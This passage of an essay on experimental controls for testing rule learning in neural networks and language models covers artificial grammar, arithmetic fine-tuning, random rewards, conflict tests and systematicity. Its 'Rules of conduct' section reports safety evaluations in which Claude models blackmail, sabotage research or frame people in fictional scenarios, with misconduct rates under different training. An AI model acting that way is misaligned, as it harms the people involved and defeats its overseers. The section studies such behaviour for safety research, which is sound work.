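Researchers can also ask some language models what rule they are using. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (Loo, Pavlick and Feiman, 2025) gave language models a task that an earlier study had given to people. The learner sees small groups of objects that vary in size, colour and shape, decides which ones are "wudsy", and is told the right answers after each group. Of the 112 rules that defined "wudsy", 34 concerned only the object's own features, such as "circle or blue", and 78 also involved the other objects in the group, such as "one of the smallest".

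Loo and colleagues compared the results with those of people and of a Bayesian rule learner, which serves as another positive control. The learner builds candidate rules from logical operators such as *and*, *or* and *not*, and gives more weight to those that fit the examples. In the last quarter of each list, the learner labelled 99.4% of objects correctly under the simpler rules and 88.1% under the rules about groups. People scored 93.2% and 79.2%, and GPT-4 scored 98.7% and 73.7%. Since even a system built to use rules made mistakes under the rules about groups, GPT-4's lower score there is weak evidence that it lacked rules.

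GPT-4's high score on the simpler rules is weak evidence too. With three sizes, three colours and three shapes, there are only 27 different objects, and each list contained about 75. If all 27 are equally likely, a learner has already seen about 91% of the objects that come up in the last quarter. Under the simpler rules an object's label never changes, so a lookup table that guessed on new objects would score about 95%, which is above the human average and not far below GPT-4's score. A lookup table would do much worse on the group rules, where the same object can be wudsy in one group and not in the next.

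In a second experiment, Loo and colleagues asked GPT-4 to state its rule before it labelled each new group. They turned the stated rules into short programs and checked whether the programs gave the same labels as GPT-4.

| | GPT-4, simpler rules | Bayesian learner, simpler rules | GPT-4, group rules | Bayesian learner, group rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, last quarter | 93.4% | 99.4% | 68.7% | 88.1% |
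| Labels that fit the learner's own rule | 96.3% | 90.2% | 95.5% | 89.6% |
| Final rule equivalent to the true one | 44.1% | 82.4% | 0% | 22.7% |

The Bayesian learner sometimes departs from its own rule because its designers gave it some random error to match people. The figures for group rules in the middle row come from a sample of one fifth of those rules.

Loo and colleagues take the close fit between GPT-4's rules and its labels as evidence that both come from a common representation. This evidence is weaker for the simpler rules, because several different rules can fit the same labels almost equally well. GPT-4 ended with the true rule in only 44.1% of cases, yet the true rule agrees with 93.4% of its labels in the last quarter. The group rules provide better evidence, because the true rule agrees with only 68.7% of GPT-4's labels, while the rules it stated agree with about 95%. When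 GPT-4 stated a wrong rule, its labels were usually wrong in the way that rule predicts.

But GPT-4 wrote the rule first and could read it while choosing the labels. The written rule may have guided those labels, in which case they don't show how GPT-4 labels objects when it isn't asked for a rule. It seems to label somewhat differently when it has to state rules, since its accuracy fell from 98.7% to 93.4% on the simpler rules and from 73.7% to 68.7% on the others. Asking for the labels first would avoid this problem, but the model could then invent a rule to fit the labels it had already given.

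Loo and colleagues also compared patterns of mistakes, using Gemma-7B, a smaller model whose weights are public. After they trained it further on people's answers, it accounted for 84.8% of the variation in human answers to new lists, a better fit than the Bayesian learner's. Training it on the correct answers instead produced a fit of only 57.6%, so the resemblance isn't just a result of getting the task right. The resemblance carried over to 20 rules left out of the training, but hardly at all to rules about which colour was in the majority, a concept missing from the other rules. This suggests that the extra training taught the model something about the parts the rules are built from, or made it use what it had already learned about them. Loo and colleagues leave open whether those parts are the standard logical operators.

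The wording of GPT-4's rules complicates the contrast between rules and examples. For "same color as another object", its final rule was "large circle or medium triangle or (small circle and (not green))". This rule names no particular object, but it covers only three small sets, eight of the 27 possible objects in all, and it fitted only 39% of the labels that GPT-4 had already seen. Loo and colleagues observe that many of its rules for groups seem to string together the features of earlier wudsy objects. A model can state a rule and label objects by it even when the rule is little more than a summary of remembered examples.

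## Controls from which the rule is missing

The rule learner and the exemplar model are different systems from GPT-J, so they may differ from it in much more than whether they use rules. A negative control can avoid this problem by keeping the same learner and removing the rule. The simplest version in artificial grammar learning is a group of people who judge the test strings without first studying any training strings.

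### People who studied nothing

Untrained people should score 50% if they guess whether strings are grammatical. Reber and Perruchet (2003), in *The use of control groups in artificial grammar learning*, list 16 untrained groups, including three of their own, with scores from 45% to 60%. The average was 50.4%, which suggests that people don't work out the grammar during the test, since that would push most scores above 50%. Reber and Perruchet suspected instead that untrained people go by how regular a string looks, which would put their scores above 50% when the grammatical strings happen to look more regular and below 50% when the ungrammatical ones do.

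Researchers often allowed for this by subtracting the untrained group's score from the trained group's. Let $b_T$ and $b_C$ be the effect of such biases on the trained group and the control group, and $L$ the effect of learning the grammar. The two scores are then

$$T = 50 + b_T + L \qquad\qquad C = 50 + b_C$$

and the difference between them is

$$T - C = L + (b_T - b_C)$$

The subtraction measures learning only if the biases affect both groups equally. Reber and Perruchet call this the additivity assumption because, under it, learning adds to the biases without changing them. They argue that it can't hold in general. Someone who judges every string correctly is no longer influenced by irrelevant features, so at some point training must replace the biases.

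If the trained group scores 50% and the untrained group 40%, the ten-point difference does not show that anyone learned the grammar. The trained people may have learned only that a regular appearance is no guide, and now be guessing. In that case $b_C$ is −10, and $b_T$ and $L$ are both zero. Equal scores do not rule out learning either. If both groups score 60%, the trained group may have reached that score through the grammar and the untrained group through a lucky bias.

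In Reber and Perruchet's first experiment, 30 students memorised grammatical strings for five minutes and judged 40 new ones, while 30 others judged the same strings without training. The untrained students tended to accept strings with few different letters and to reject strings with a doubled letter, perhaps because the instructions had warned them that the task wasn't easy. The trained students showed neither tendency.

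About half of each group saw strings made of letters that are rare in French, and the rest saw the same strings in common letters. The trained students scored almost the same with rare letters (55.6%) as with common ones (56.2%), while the untrained students scored 44.6% with rare letters and 51.3% with common ones. Subtracting the untrained scores from the trained scores would therefore give a learning effect of 11 points with rare letters and 5 with common ones, and most of that difference comes from the untrained students.

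Reber and Perruchet conclude that the main use of any control group is to check whether the test strings are balanced. They say that researchers can compare the trained group with chance if the control group scores close to 50%, but otherwise have no proper way to measure how much the trained group learned. People can also score near 50% without guessing. In the untrained group that scored 51.3%, grammaticality and five simple features of the strings explained 68% of the variation in how often people accepted each string. Their strong biases happened to cancel out on those strings, but might not on others.

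### Training on scrambled strings

In a closer control, people study material that doesn't follow the grammar. Reber and Perruchet's second experiment compared four groups on the same test.

| Group | What people studied | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | No strings | 48.8% |
| Random | Strings of randomly chosen letters | 59.2% |
| Shuffled | The grammatical strings with their letters in random order | 53.9% |
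| Grammar | The grammatical strings | 55.3% |

The grammar group did significantly better than the untrained group, which would normally count as evidence of learning. But it did not do significantly better than the shuffled group, and the random group scored higher still. Reber and Perruchet had no good explanation for the random group's result. One of that group's strings also appeared in the test as a grammatical string, but leaving it out made almost no difference. Shuffling did not remove the grammar completely, since one of the 20 shuffled strings, XHXXZQ, kept its original order.

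Reber and Perruchet reject untrained control groups and recommend that the control group's training match the real training in everything except what the researcher wants to test. The right control therefore depends on the claim. Shuffling the letters breaks up the permissible pairs and triples as well as the grammar, so a group that beats the shuffled group may have learned only those fragments. Most of the toy models of 1996 stored nothing else. To show that people had learned more than fragments, a researcher would need control strings that contain the same fragments but break the grammar.

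### Answers that follow no rule

Language models make closer matching possible, because researchers can train exact copies of one model on different answers. *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (Marques, Cesar and colleagues, 2026) describes software for such experiments but reports no results. The software fine-tunes (further trains) a small language model on 57 of the 81 additions from 1 + 1 to 9 + 9, then tests it on the other 24. Under one of the rules, the answer is the correct sum plus 18, so 5 + 2 is 25 and 5 + 4 is 27.

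Suppose 5 + 3 is one of the 24 held-out additions, and the rule gives 26. In the control, a copy of the same model trains on the same 57 additions, but each answer is the true sum plus its own random offset between 1 and 18. If the offsets are 4 for 5 + 2 and 13 for 5 + 4, the answers are 11 and 22, which don't help the copy predict the answer to 5 + 3. Even a copy that adds perfectly has a 1 in 18 chance of guessing it, so the control should get about one of the 24 right. If the copy trained on the rule gets 20 right, neither luck nor memory of the 57 additions can explain its score.

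The control isn't perfectly matched, since the rule's answers run from 20 to 36 and the control's can run from 3 to 36. A model that gave the rule's most common answer, 28, every time would be right on 9 of the 81 additions, or 11%, about twice the rate expected of the control. Marques and colleagues use a better control for a second rule, which adds 18 if the first number is at least as large as the second and 9 if it is smaller. That control uses exactly the same 81 answers but shuffles them over the additions. (Control tasks for probes, which are small classifiers that researchers train on a network's internal activity, rest on the same idea.)

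Both controls remove the similarity between neighbouring answers as well as the rule. An exemplar model could get 26 for 5 + 3 by averaging its stored answers for 5 + 2 and 5 + 4, which are 25 and 27. This method fails in the controls, where neighbouring additions have unrelated answers. A model that beats its control must therefore be using some pattern in the answers, but that pattern could be this similarity rather than the rule.

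A copy can also pass a significance test without following the rule. Marques and colleagues compare the two copies with a Fisher exact test, which gives the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the training made no difference. If the control gets 1 of 24 new additions right, the other copy needs only 6 right to pass the usual 5% threshold, and it would still get three quarters of them wrong.

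### Rewards that carry no information

Some models improve a great deal even when their training contains no information about which answers are right. In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers and training makes the rewarded ones, normally only the correct ones, more likely. Shao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards*, gave out rewards at random and still raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a mathematics test by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Comparing the correctly rewarded model only with the original would lead someone to credit the correct rewards with all 29.1 points. Subtracting the random-reward control leaves 7.7 points, but this figure again depends on additivity, because correct rewards may produce part of the gain in a different way.

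*Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that these gains did not carry over to models from the Llama and OLMo2 families, and describes three competing explanations. The random rewards may strengthen habits the model already had, they may work better on models that were already strong, or the model may have seen the test before. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of problems, and Llama3.1-8B for only 3.8%.

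Memory of the test can't be the whole explanation, because *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found large gains on newly generated arithmetic problems. The study used versions of OLMo-2 saved at different points in its original training. For a version from the end of the main stage, correct rewards raised the score by 79.5 points on average and random rewards by 4.3. For a slightly later version, random rewards raised it by 26.8 points. A small gain from random rewards in one version of a model therefore doesn't show that the next version would need correct rewards to improve.

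### Withholding the rule

If the rule is in the prompt, the control can leave it out. *ICLWorld* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents 160 tasks for AI agents, here models that operate a computer or a simulated robot. Each task has a rule that the agent couldn't infer from the goal, such as capitalising only the final letter of every song title. The agent learns the rule from a written description or from a video of someone applying it. Liu and colleagues also ran three models on a subset of the tasks with the goal alone. The table gives the success rates on the 37 computer tasks in this subset.

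| Model | No rule | Written rule | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.4% | 67.6% | 75.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2.7% | 24.3% | 8.1% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 8.1% | 21.6% | 21.6% |

Six runs succeeded without the rule, and Liu and colleagues trace each one to a default behaviour that happened to match it. Three came from a task that involved merging conflicting records, where all three models kept the newer value of each field, as the missing rule required. In another run, a model had to open a safe cell on each of three Minesweeper boards and chose the first one in reading order, which the rule also required.

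When an agent can complete a task without the rule, its success with the rule in the prompt is poor evidence that it follows the rule, because it might have done the same anyway. This matters most for GLM-5.3-Flash, which completed three tasks without the rule and only eight with it. Leaving out the tasks that a model can complete without the rule would give a fairer score. When a model has already trained on made-up answers, Marques and colleagues similarly exclude any new addition whose made-up answer happens to equal the rule's.

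Without the rule, none of the models completed any of the 17 robot tasks in the subset. That is weak evidence about GLM-5.3-Flash, because it completed none with the written rule either.

Liu and colleagues wrote three versions of each rule but judged the runs without a rule by only one of them. The agent's default behaviour might fail under that version and succeed under another. In the number game 2048, for example, a rule to maximise the score matches a common objective of the game, while a rule to keep the largest tile in a corner does not. Replacing one version with another is a closer control than deleting the rule, because the agent still receives a rule and faces the same situation. GPT-6 Astra, which learned from videos, succeeded under all three versions on 37.8% of the computer tasks. No fixed default could do that, so the supplied rule must have affected its behaviour on those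 tasks. This is evidence about the model together with its prompt, not about its weights alone.

### Rules of conduct

A principle such as "don't harm people to avoid being shut down" is also a rule, and good scores on safety tests can suggest that a model has internalised it, just as good scores on reasoning tests can suggest that it has internalised a rule of reasoning. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, studied how different kinds of training affect safety scores. Their tests place a model in fictional situations where it could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 took such an option after different kinds of further training, averaged over the three situations.

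| Further training | Amount of text | Misconduct on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar situations in which the assistant behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar situations in which it also reasons about its values | about 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More of the same, with reasoning | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Conversations in which a user faces a dilemma and asks for advice | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

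Training on similar situations and training on advice led to equally good scores on this test, but not elsewhere. On Kutasov and colleagues' automated audit, which covers a wider range of misconduct, training on similar situations didn't reduce misconduct, whereas the model trained on advice had the best overall result. They report a similar pattern in released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on situations like those in the test and almost never blackmailed anyone there, but it misbehaved in very different situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. According to *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's shorter account of the work, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has a perfect score on the blackmail test. Haiku 4.5 was also trained on similar situations, so a perfect score doesn't show which kind of training produced it.

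The models trained on similar situations are a rough negative control. They reached about 1% on the test without behaving better on the audit, so a score of 1% is weak evidence that a model has internalised a general principle. But the audit result doesn't prove that these models had no principle, because a model might internalise a narrow one against sabotage and blackmail and still misbehave in ways it doesn't cover.

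The advice training is better evidence that the model learned something general, because the user faces the dilemma in training and the model faces it in the test. A principle that applies to anyone would explain why the effect carried over, but so might a habit of writing carefully about ethics whenever a situation looks tense. In an experiment on research sabotage, Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often if the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Its good conduct there depended partly on the name Claude, which would not happen if it had internalised a rule against sabotage as such.

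One comparison by Kutasov and colleagues comes close to a matched control. To produce the advice, Claude drafted an answer to each question and then rewrote it to follow the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should think and behave. When the researchers left out the rewriting, misconduct was 19% instead of about 1%, so practice in giving advice explains little of the improvement. But the rewritten answers may also have differed in length, tone or general quality, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the principles.

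In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. In a similar comparison with stories alone, the baseline had no document training, so the two models differed in the amount of training text as well as its content. Kutasov and colleagues say that they don't know which features of the stories matter, and that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might be enough. A matched control would use the same number of documents, written by the same model in the same formats, but about a code of conduct unrelated to harming people. If such documents reduced blackmail to 25%, the principles in the constitution could hardly be responsible for most of the effect.

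Kutasov and colleagues also recognise that a model might learn to recite the constitution without acting on it. They found that models which remembered it better blackmailed less, and concluded that the models had "somewhat" internalised its content. But these models had trained on different amounts of text, and more text could improve memory and conduct separately. A control code would also show whether models behave better when they have a good memory of any such document.

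### Matching the control to the model

Ideally, a model and its control differ only in whether their data follows the rule. Both datasets should contain the same inputs and answers, equally often, as the shuffled additions do. The two models should also have had the same earlier exposure to the test, which is hard to arrange between model families such as Qwen and Llama. Starting with two copies of one model avoids that problem.

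Copies also have equal capacity, but models of equal size don't always learn equally well. Mao and colleagues took two versions of OLMo-2 with the same number of weights, saved at different points in its training, and trained them on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. With one set of answers, the later version gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one gained 2.9. A control should therefore match the model's starting point as well as its size.

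Equal training effort is harder to define. Unrelated answers can take longer to learn than answers that follow a rule, so after the same number of training steps the control may get fewer of its own answers right. Training it until it gets as many right gives it more training. Marques and colleagues keep the number of steps equal and report how many of the training additions each copy gets right, which shows whether the control has learned the answers it was trained on. Unequal effort isn't always a problem. The advice data in *Teaching Claude Why* worked as well as a set about 28 times larger, so extra training can't explain its success.

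Prompts matter during both training and testing. In one experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the mathematics questions with random tokens and gave random rewards. When the prompt still included an instruction to solve the problem, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. Without the instruction, every recorded score stayed between 14.5% and 23%. A control without the instruction would therefore have made random rewards look useless. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a related point about studies that claim reinforcement learning improves reasoning. The original model may do much better with a few worked examples in its prompt, which require no training, so a trained model should at least beat that score.

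Both the model and the control need several runs with different random seeds, the numbers that determine chance events such as the order of the examples. The average gain of 26.8 points from random rewards came mainly from four of eight runs. *The two clocks and the innovation window* (2026) found similar variation in whether networks learned a rule at all. In one difficult setting, only one of three runs with the same design and data learned it. In another, two runs learned it and the third increasingly memorised its examples. If a control succeeds in half of its runs, a single run has a 50% chance of failing, but the chance that eight runs all fail is only 0.4%.

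## Tests on which the rule and a shortcut give different answers

Researchers can also leave the rule in the training data and choose test inputs on which a suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer. The rule and the shortcut always agree in training, so the network could learn either, and its answers on the test inputs indicate which one it learned. The triple *ti ga ti* in the toy task and Li and Webb's test with swapped roles are conflict tests of this kind.

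### Swapping the letters in T5

Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues ran their conflict tests in 2022 on a version of T5 with 220 million weights. Models have improved so much since then that the results are out of date, but the design is still useful. They gave T5 four tasks with short strings of letters. In the first, T5 had to copy or reverse a string, depending on an instruction at the start of the input. In the other three, it had to decide whether the second half of a string copied or reversed the first half, whether a string was a palindrome (the same forwards and backwards), or whether any letter occurred more than once.

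Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues tested each task in two ways. In the first, they fine-tuned T5 on strings of the letters *a* to *j* and tested it on strings of the letters *k* to *t*. In the second, they used a different set of letters for each answer during training. For example, every palindrome might use *a* to *j* and every other string *k* to *t*. They then swapped the two sets in the test, so a network that recognised palindromes would still be right, but one that had learned which letters go with which answer would always be wrong. In some runs, they also swapped the sets in 1% or 10% of the training examples to give T5 some counterexamples to the shortcut.

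Each table cell gives the share of correct answers for each of the two kinds of test item, in the order named on the left.

| Task | New letters | Swapped letters | Swapped, 1% counterexamples | Swapped, 10% counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying / reversing | 1.00 / .97 | .75 / .72 | 1.00 / .99 | 1.00 / .99 |
| Detecting copies / reversals | 1.00 / .88 | .00 / .00 | 1.00 / .94 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
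| Palindromes / other strings | 1.00 / .90 | .07 / .00 | .09 / .02 | .90 / .91 |
| Repetition / no repetition | .96 / 1.00 | .08 / .10 | .27 / .12 | .30 / .10 |

The scores near zero are better evidence for the shortcut than scores of 50% would have been. Suppose a network answers a share $r$ of the test items by the rule and a share $s$ by the shortcut, and guesses the rest. The rule is always right on this test, the shortcut is always wrong, and guesses are right half the time, so the accuracy is

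$$A = r + \frac{1 - r - s}{2} = \frac{1 + r - s}{2}$$

A network that had learned nothing would score 50%. Any score below that means that $s$ is larger than $r$. For repetition detection without counterexamples, the average of the two scores is 9%, so $s - r$ is .82 and the shortcut must account for at least 82% of the answers. (The average is the right figure to use, because a network that always said "repetition" would score 100% on one kind of string and 0% on the other.)

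When the letters in training gave no clue to the answer, T5 got at least 96% on repetition detection with new letters. The swapped test therefore shows which solution T5 came to rely on when both the rule and the shortcut were available, not that it was unable to learn the rule.

Counterexamples in 10% of the training data were enough for palindromes but not for repetition, apparently because T5 mostly failed to learn the repetition counterexamples. A network that relied only on the letters would get 90% of these training examples right. T5 got 93% of the strings with a repetition right and 91% of those without. If it got all the ordinary examples right, it must have got 30% and 10% of the counterexamples right, the same as its scores on the swapped test. Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues suggest that repetition is harder to detect because the two matching letters can be anywhere in the string,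 whereas a palindrome requires matches between fixed positions.

T5 did much better at copying and reversing, with 72% to 75% correct even without counterexamples. Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues explain this by treating the input and output as a memory outside the network. It may also matter that the instruction specifies which operation to apply, whereas in the other tasks T5 has to work out the answer from the string itself.

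The high scores on new letters are ambiguous evidence for rules. Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues give an example with two tokens whose embeddings are (0, 1) and (1, 0). A network that compares either token with itself, number by number, makes the same two comparisons: 0 with 0 and 1 with 1. What it learned about one token could therefore help it recognise a repetition of the other, even if it had no general rule about identity. This explanation is hypothetical, but the test can't provide evidence against it, because comparing the numbers also gives the right answer for new letters. T5's original training also included all twenty letters.

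### Statistical cues in logic problems

Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues planted their shortcut, but some tasks contain shortcuts that nobody put there. In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) trained BERT on simple logic problems. Each problem lists facts, such as "Alice is happy", and if-then rules, and asks whether a further statement about Alice follows. Applying the rules to the known facts until nothing new follows always gives the answer.

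Zhang and colleagues first proved that BERT can represent this procedure. They set its weights by hand so that each layer after the first carried out one step of reasoning, and this network solved every problem that needed ten or fewer steps. The network is a positive control, because its success shows that neither the problems nor BERT's design prevents a perfect score.

They then generated problems in two ways. In the "facts first" method, they chose facts and if-then rules at random and worked out the answers. In the "answers first" method, they decided which statements were true and then chose facts and if-then rules that fitted. Both methods could produce any problem in the set, but with different probabilities. The table gives the percentage of correct answers by the number of steps the problem needed.

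| Training problems | Test problems | No steps | 3 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts first | Facts first | 99.9 | 99.3 | 95.5 |
| Facts first | Answers first | 99.8 | 96.0 | 57.3 |
| Answers first | Answers first | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.0 |
| Answers first | Facts first | 97.3 | 54.2 | 69.2 |

The number of steps can't explain the 57.3%, because the same network solved 95.5% of the six-step problems from its own generator. Training on both kinds of problem didn't remove the difficulty. When Zhang and colleagues slightly changed the "answers first" method, the score on six-step problems fell to 55.2%.

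One cue was the number of if-then rules in a problem, because more rules make more statements provable. Among the "facts first" problems, the answer was "true" for 92.7% of those with 80 rules and 49.9% of those with 38. Zhang and colleagues removed this cue from most of the training data by discarding problems until "true" and "false" were equally common for each number of rules up to 80. BERT's score on six-step "answers first" problems then rose from 57.3% to 68.1%. BERT had evidently used the cue, but it still did not reason correctly after the cue was removed.

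Removing every cue would be impractical. If a share $p$ of the problems with some feature have the answer "true", and $p$ is more than half, balancing them leaves only a share $2(1-p)$. To end up with as many problems as before, one has to generate

$$k = \frac{1}{2(1-p)}$$

times as many. For problems with 15 facts, $p$ is .908 and $k$ is about 5.5. If one also fixes the average length of the if-then rules, $p$ rises to .975 and $k$ to 20. Fixing the number of if-then rules as well raises $k$ to about 56.

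Zhang and colleagues conclude that BERT had not learned to reason, which is right for the general procedure. But the network trained on "facts first" problems solved at least 99.3% of the "answers first" problems that needed no more than two steps, so it may have learned a procedure that works for short chains of reasoning.

### Removing the neighbours of a test case

An exemplar model has no single cue that a researcher can reverse, but it depends on training examples similar to the test cases. In *Case-Based or Rule-Based*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024) therefore removed the closest training examples. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-2 on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, leaving out the 441 sums in which both numbers were from 40 to 60. The remaining sums made up more than 95% of the total and included every token in the test.

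GPT-2 scored 100% when a random 30% of the sums were missing from training, so it had enough data to learn the task. When Hu and colleagues removed the square instead, GPT-2 still did well on sums near the square's edge but failed on those near the middle. When they removed a smaller square, with sides of 10, it got everything right. They found similar areas of failure in larger models, including Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5.

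Success near the edge of the square and failure in the middle fit a method based on similar examples better than column-by-column addition. The square contains every sum in which both tens digits are 4 or 5, so a network that added column by column might never have learned to add those digits in the tens column. But it should then fail on 41 + 41, near the edge, as well as on 50 + 50, in the middle.

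The errors changed when Hu and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write out its working digit by digit. The model got 42 + 43 right but 47 + 48 wrong. The second sum requires 4 + 4 + 1 in the tens column, and no training example contained that step. Hu and colleagues count this as reasoning from cases too, but it is weaker evidence. A system could follow the rule for column addition and look up each column in a memorised table, and it would fail on 47 + 48 if the table had no entry for 4 + 4 + 1. The table would need only 200 entries, one for each combination of two digits and a carry of 0 or 1, and Hu and colleagues accept that rule-based reasoning can rely on a limited set of memorised steps. Removing the square from the training data therefore removed a step that such a system would need.

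### The dispute over Lake and Baroni's network

In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks don't explain why human abilities come in related groups. Anyone who understands "John saw Mary" can also understand "Mary saw John". A system that combines symbols by rule has both abilities for the same reason, but nothing about a neural network guarantees that one comes with the other. Lake and Baroni (2023) announced in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* that they had met this challenge.

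They trained a transformer on many small invented languages whose words stand for coloured circles or for operations on them. If *dax* means a red circle and *blicket* means "three times", then *dax blicket* means three red circles. For each language, the network received 14 examples and had to interpret new combinations of the words without any change to its weights. This is a form of meta-learning, in which a system practises on many learning problems so that it can solve a new one from a few examples.

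Lake and Baroni's best network got every test instruction right when they took its most probable answers. When they sampled its answers according to the probabilities it assigned, it got 82.4% right, compared with 80.7% for 25 people, and made some of the same kinds of mistake. They also reported that it could infer rules it had not met in training.

Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, tested a version of the network that Lake and Baroni had trained only on correct answers. The operations in its training produced between two and eight circles. Within that range, a general ability to repeat an item any number of times gives the same answers as seven separate patterns, one for each number. The network could learn from examples to repeat an item two to eight times, with accuracy falling as the number rose. It could not learn to repeat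 an item once or nine times, which are outside the range. When Goodale and Mascarenhas trained a new network without any operations of length four, it did not reliably learn "four times", although its training included smaller and larger numbers.

Of these results, the failure at nine is the weakest evidence that the network lacks the rule, because a network that had learned never to produce a ninth circle would fail there even if it had the rule. In *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer in the same way and gave it the first eight circles of longer answers. It stopped there with a probability of at least 98%. This limit can't explain the failures at one and four, which need shorter answers.

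Goodale and Mascarenhas also found that the network's success depended on details that shouldn't matter if it had learned a rule. They tested one instruction with 4,320 assignments of words to meanings. The network gave the intended answer for 46% of them, or 70% if another reasonable reading of the instruction also counts. It gave the intended answer 62% of the time when the colour it had to use in a new way was green, but only 16% when that colour was yellow.

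Lake privately suggested shuffling the examples, in case their original order had caused the errors. Shuffling raised the share of intended answers to 64% overall and 41% for yellow. But a network that applied the rules systematically would not have depended so much on the order or the colour.

In the network's defence, Lake and Baroni compared it with people, who also make mistakes. Goodale and Mascarenhas didn't give people their new tests, though they strongly suspect that people would do better, which is plausible but untested. Willkomm and colleagues note that Lake and Baroni expected the method to work only on problems like those in training. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* also found that a network could use meta-learning to combine rules correctly, for pairings of colours and animals missing from its examples.

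The two sides' results are compatible if the network can recombine familiar operations but can't learn unfamiliar ones. Willkomm and colleagues support this reading. In 178 of Lake and Baroni's 200 validation languages, the three operations had forms that had already appeared together in training, so a network could do well by combining familiar forms with new words and colours. Such a network still wouldn't be a lookup table of particular inputs. The rule "repeat the item three times" mentions no particular colour, and a network might have seven such rules without the more general rule "repeat the item *n* times". But the difference between green and yellow suggests that even the network's narrower rules may not be fully independent of their inputs.

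### Grammars of growing size

A test can also require more steps of a rule-based procedure without changing the procedure. In *RELIC*, Petty, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave language models an invented grammar and asked whether the grammar could produce a given string. The grammars had up to 500 rules for combining symbols, and the strings had up to 50 symbols. Searching for a way to build the string from the rules answers the question for a grammar of any size.

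Petty and colleagues tested eight models in spring 2025, and newer models have since superseded all of them. The eight were o3, o4-mini and three versions of GPT-4.1 from OpenAI, two small Gemma 3 models from Google, and a small version of DeepSeek-R1. o3 did best, averaging 70.4%, where guessing would give 50%. Several models did well with small grammars and short strings, but all fell to about chance with the largest grammars.

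Petty and colleagues asked GPT-5 to classify the written reasoning of the GPT-4.1 models to find out which methods those models had tried. With short strings, the models often tried to build the string from the rules. As the strings got longer, they increasingly guessed from irrelevant features, such as the string's length, and such guesses are sometimes right.

The amount of reasoning provides further evidence, even for o3 and o4-mini, whose reasoning is mostly hidden. With standard methods, the work grows with the cube of the string's length, so doubling the length takes about eight times the work. The models wrote more as strings grew longer, up to a point, then less. They had used only about a tenth of their available tokens when this happened, so they hadn't run out of space. A model that stops applying a method to long strings may still apply it to short ones, so its failure on long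 strings shows that it doesn't use the method reliably, but not that it lacks the method.

### Other causes of failure

As with the Towers of Hanoi, longer problems give a system more chances to go wrong. In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025) argue that Lake and Baroni's network is unsystematic. They concede that any current transformer will fail if a problem is long or deeply nested enough, so they give more weight to inconsistent mistakes on small problems. In one validation language, for example, the network confused a word for "twice" with a word for "three times", although the examples were enough to tell them apart.

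Hu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B to follow a written program for addition, using numbers of up to five digits. The model then got 91.1% of nine-digit sums right. Hu and colleagues examined the errors of models trained this way and found that the models always selected the right instruction but sometimes carried it out incorrectly. For instance, a model told to remove the last digit from a list might remove two.

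Researchers can separate such slips from a missing rule by keeping the length constant. Willkomm and colleagues did this with an operation that swaps the parts of an instruction before and after it. On seven-word instructions, their transformer got 74% to 78% right when one of the parts was a single word, but only 36% to 51% when both were longer, a difference that length can't explain. They also tested each part of a two-step instruction separately and found cases where the transformer got both parts right but the combination wrong. Such a failure is better evidence against a general rule for combining operations than a failure on a very long instruction.

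Trouble with tokens can't explain T5's near-zero scores, because Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues used single letters already in T5's vocabulary, and the swapped test used only letters that appeared in its fine-tuning data.

Success on a conflict test is evidence only against the shortcut that the test reverses. With 10% counterexamples, T5 got about 90% right on palindrome detection with swapped letters, so it no longer relied mainly on which letters appeared. But it might have relied on another shortcut, such as checking only whether the first and last letters match. This check would be right for every palindrome. If the other strings were random sequences drawn from ten letters, it would also be right for at least 90% of those. Strings such as *abca*, which begin and end with the same letter but aren't palindromes, would expose this shortcut. A network that also compared the second letter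 with the second-last would reject *abca* but still wrongly accept *abcdba*.

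## Interventions that test whether the rule produces the answers

A conflict test rules out one shortcut at a time, but Yang and colleagues defend their choice of task with an argument that would rule out many at once. They built their ABA and ABB problems from randomly chosen words, so nothing Llama3-70B had learned about particular words, or about which words go together, could give it the answer. They therefore consider reliable success on these problems "already strongly suggestive" of some form of symbol processing. Marcus and colleagues had used new syllables to draw a similar conclusion about infants.

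According to the defence, the necessity premise holds because a model without a rule would have nothing to base its answers on. This rules out item statistics learned in training as an alternative to a rule. It doesn't rule out a toy model that stores the triple in the prompt and matches fragments against it, or a list with one entry per token for each pattern. But Yang and colleagues don't rely on the defence alone, and most of their study concerns what happens inside the model before it answers.

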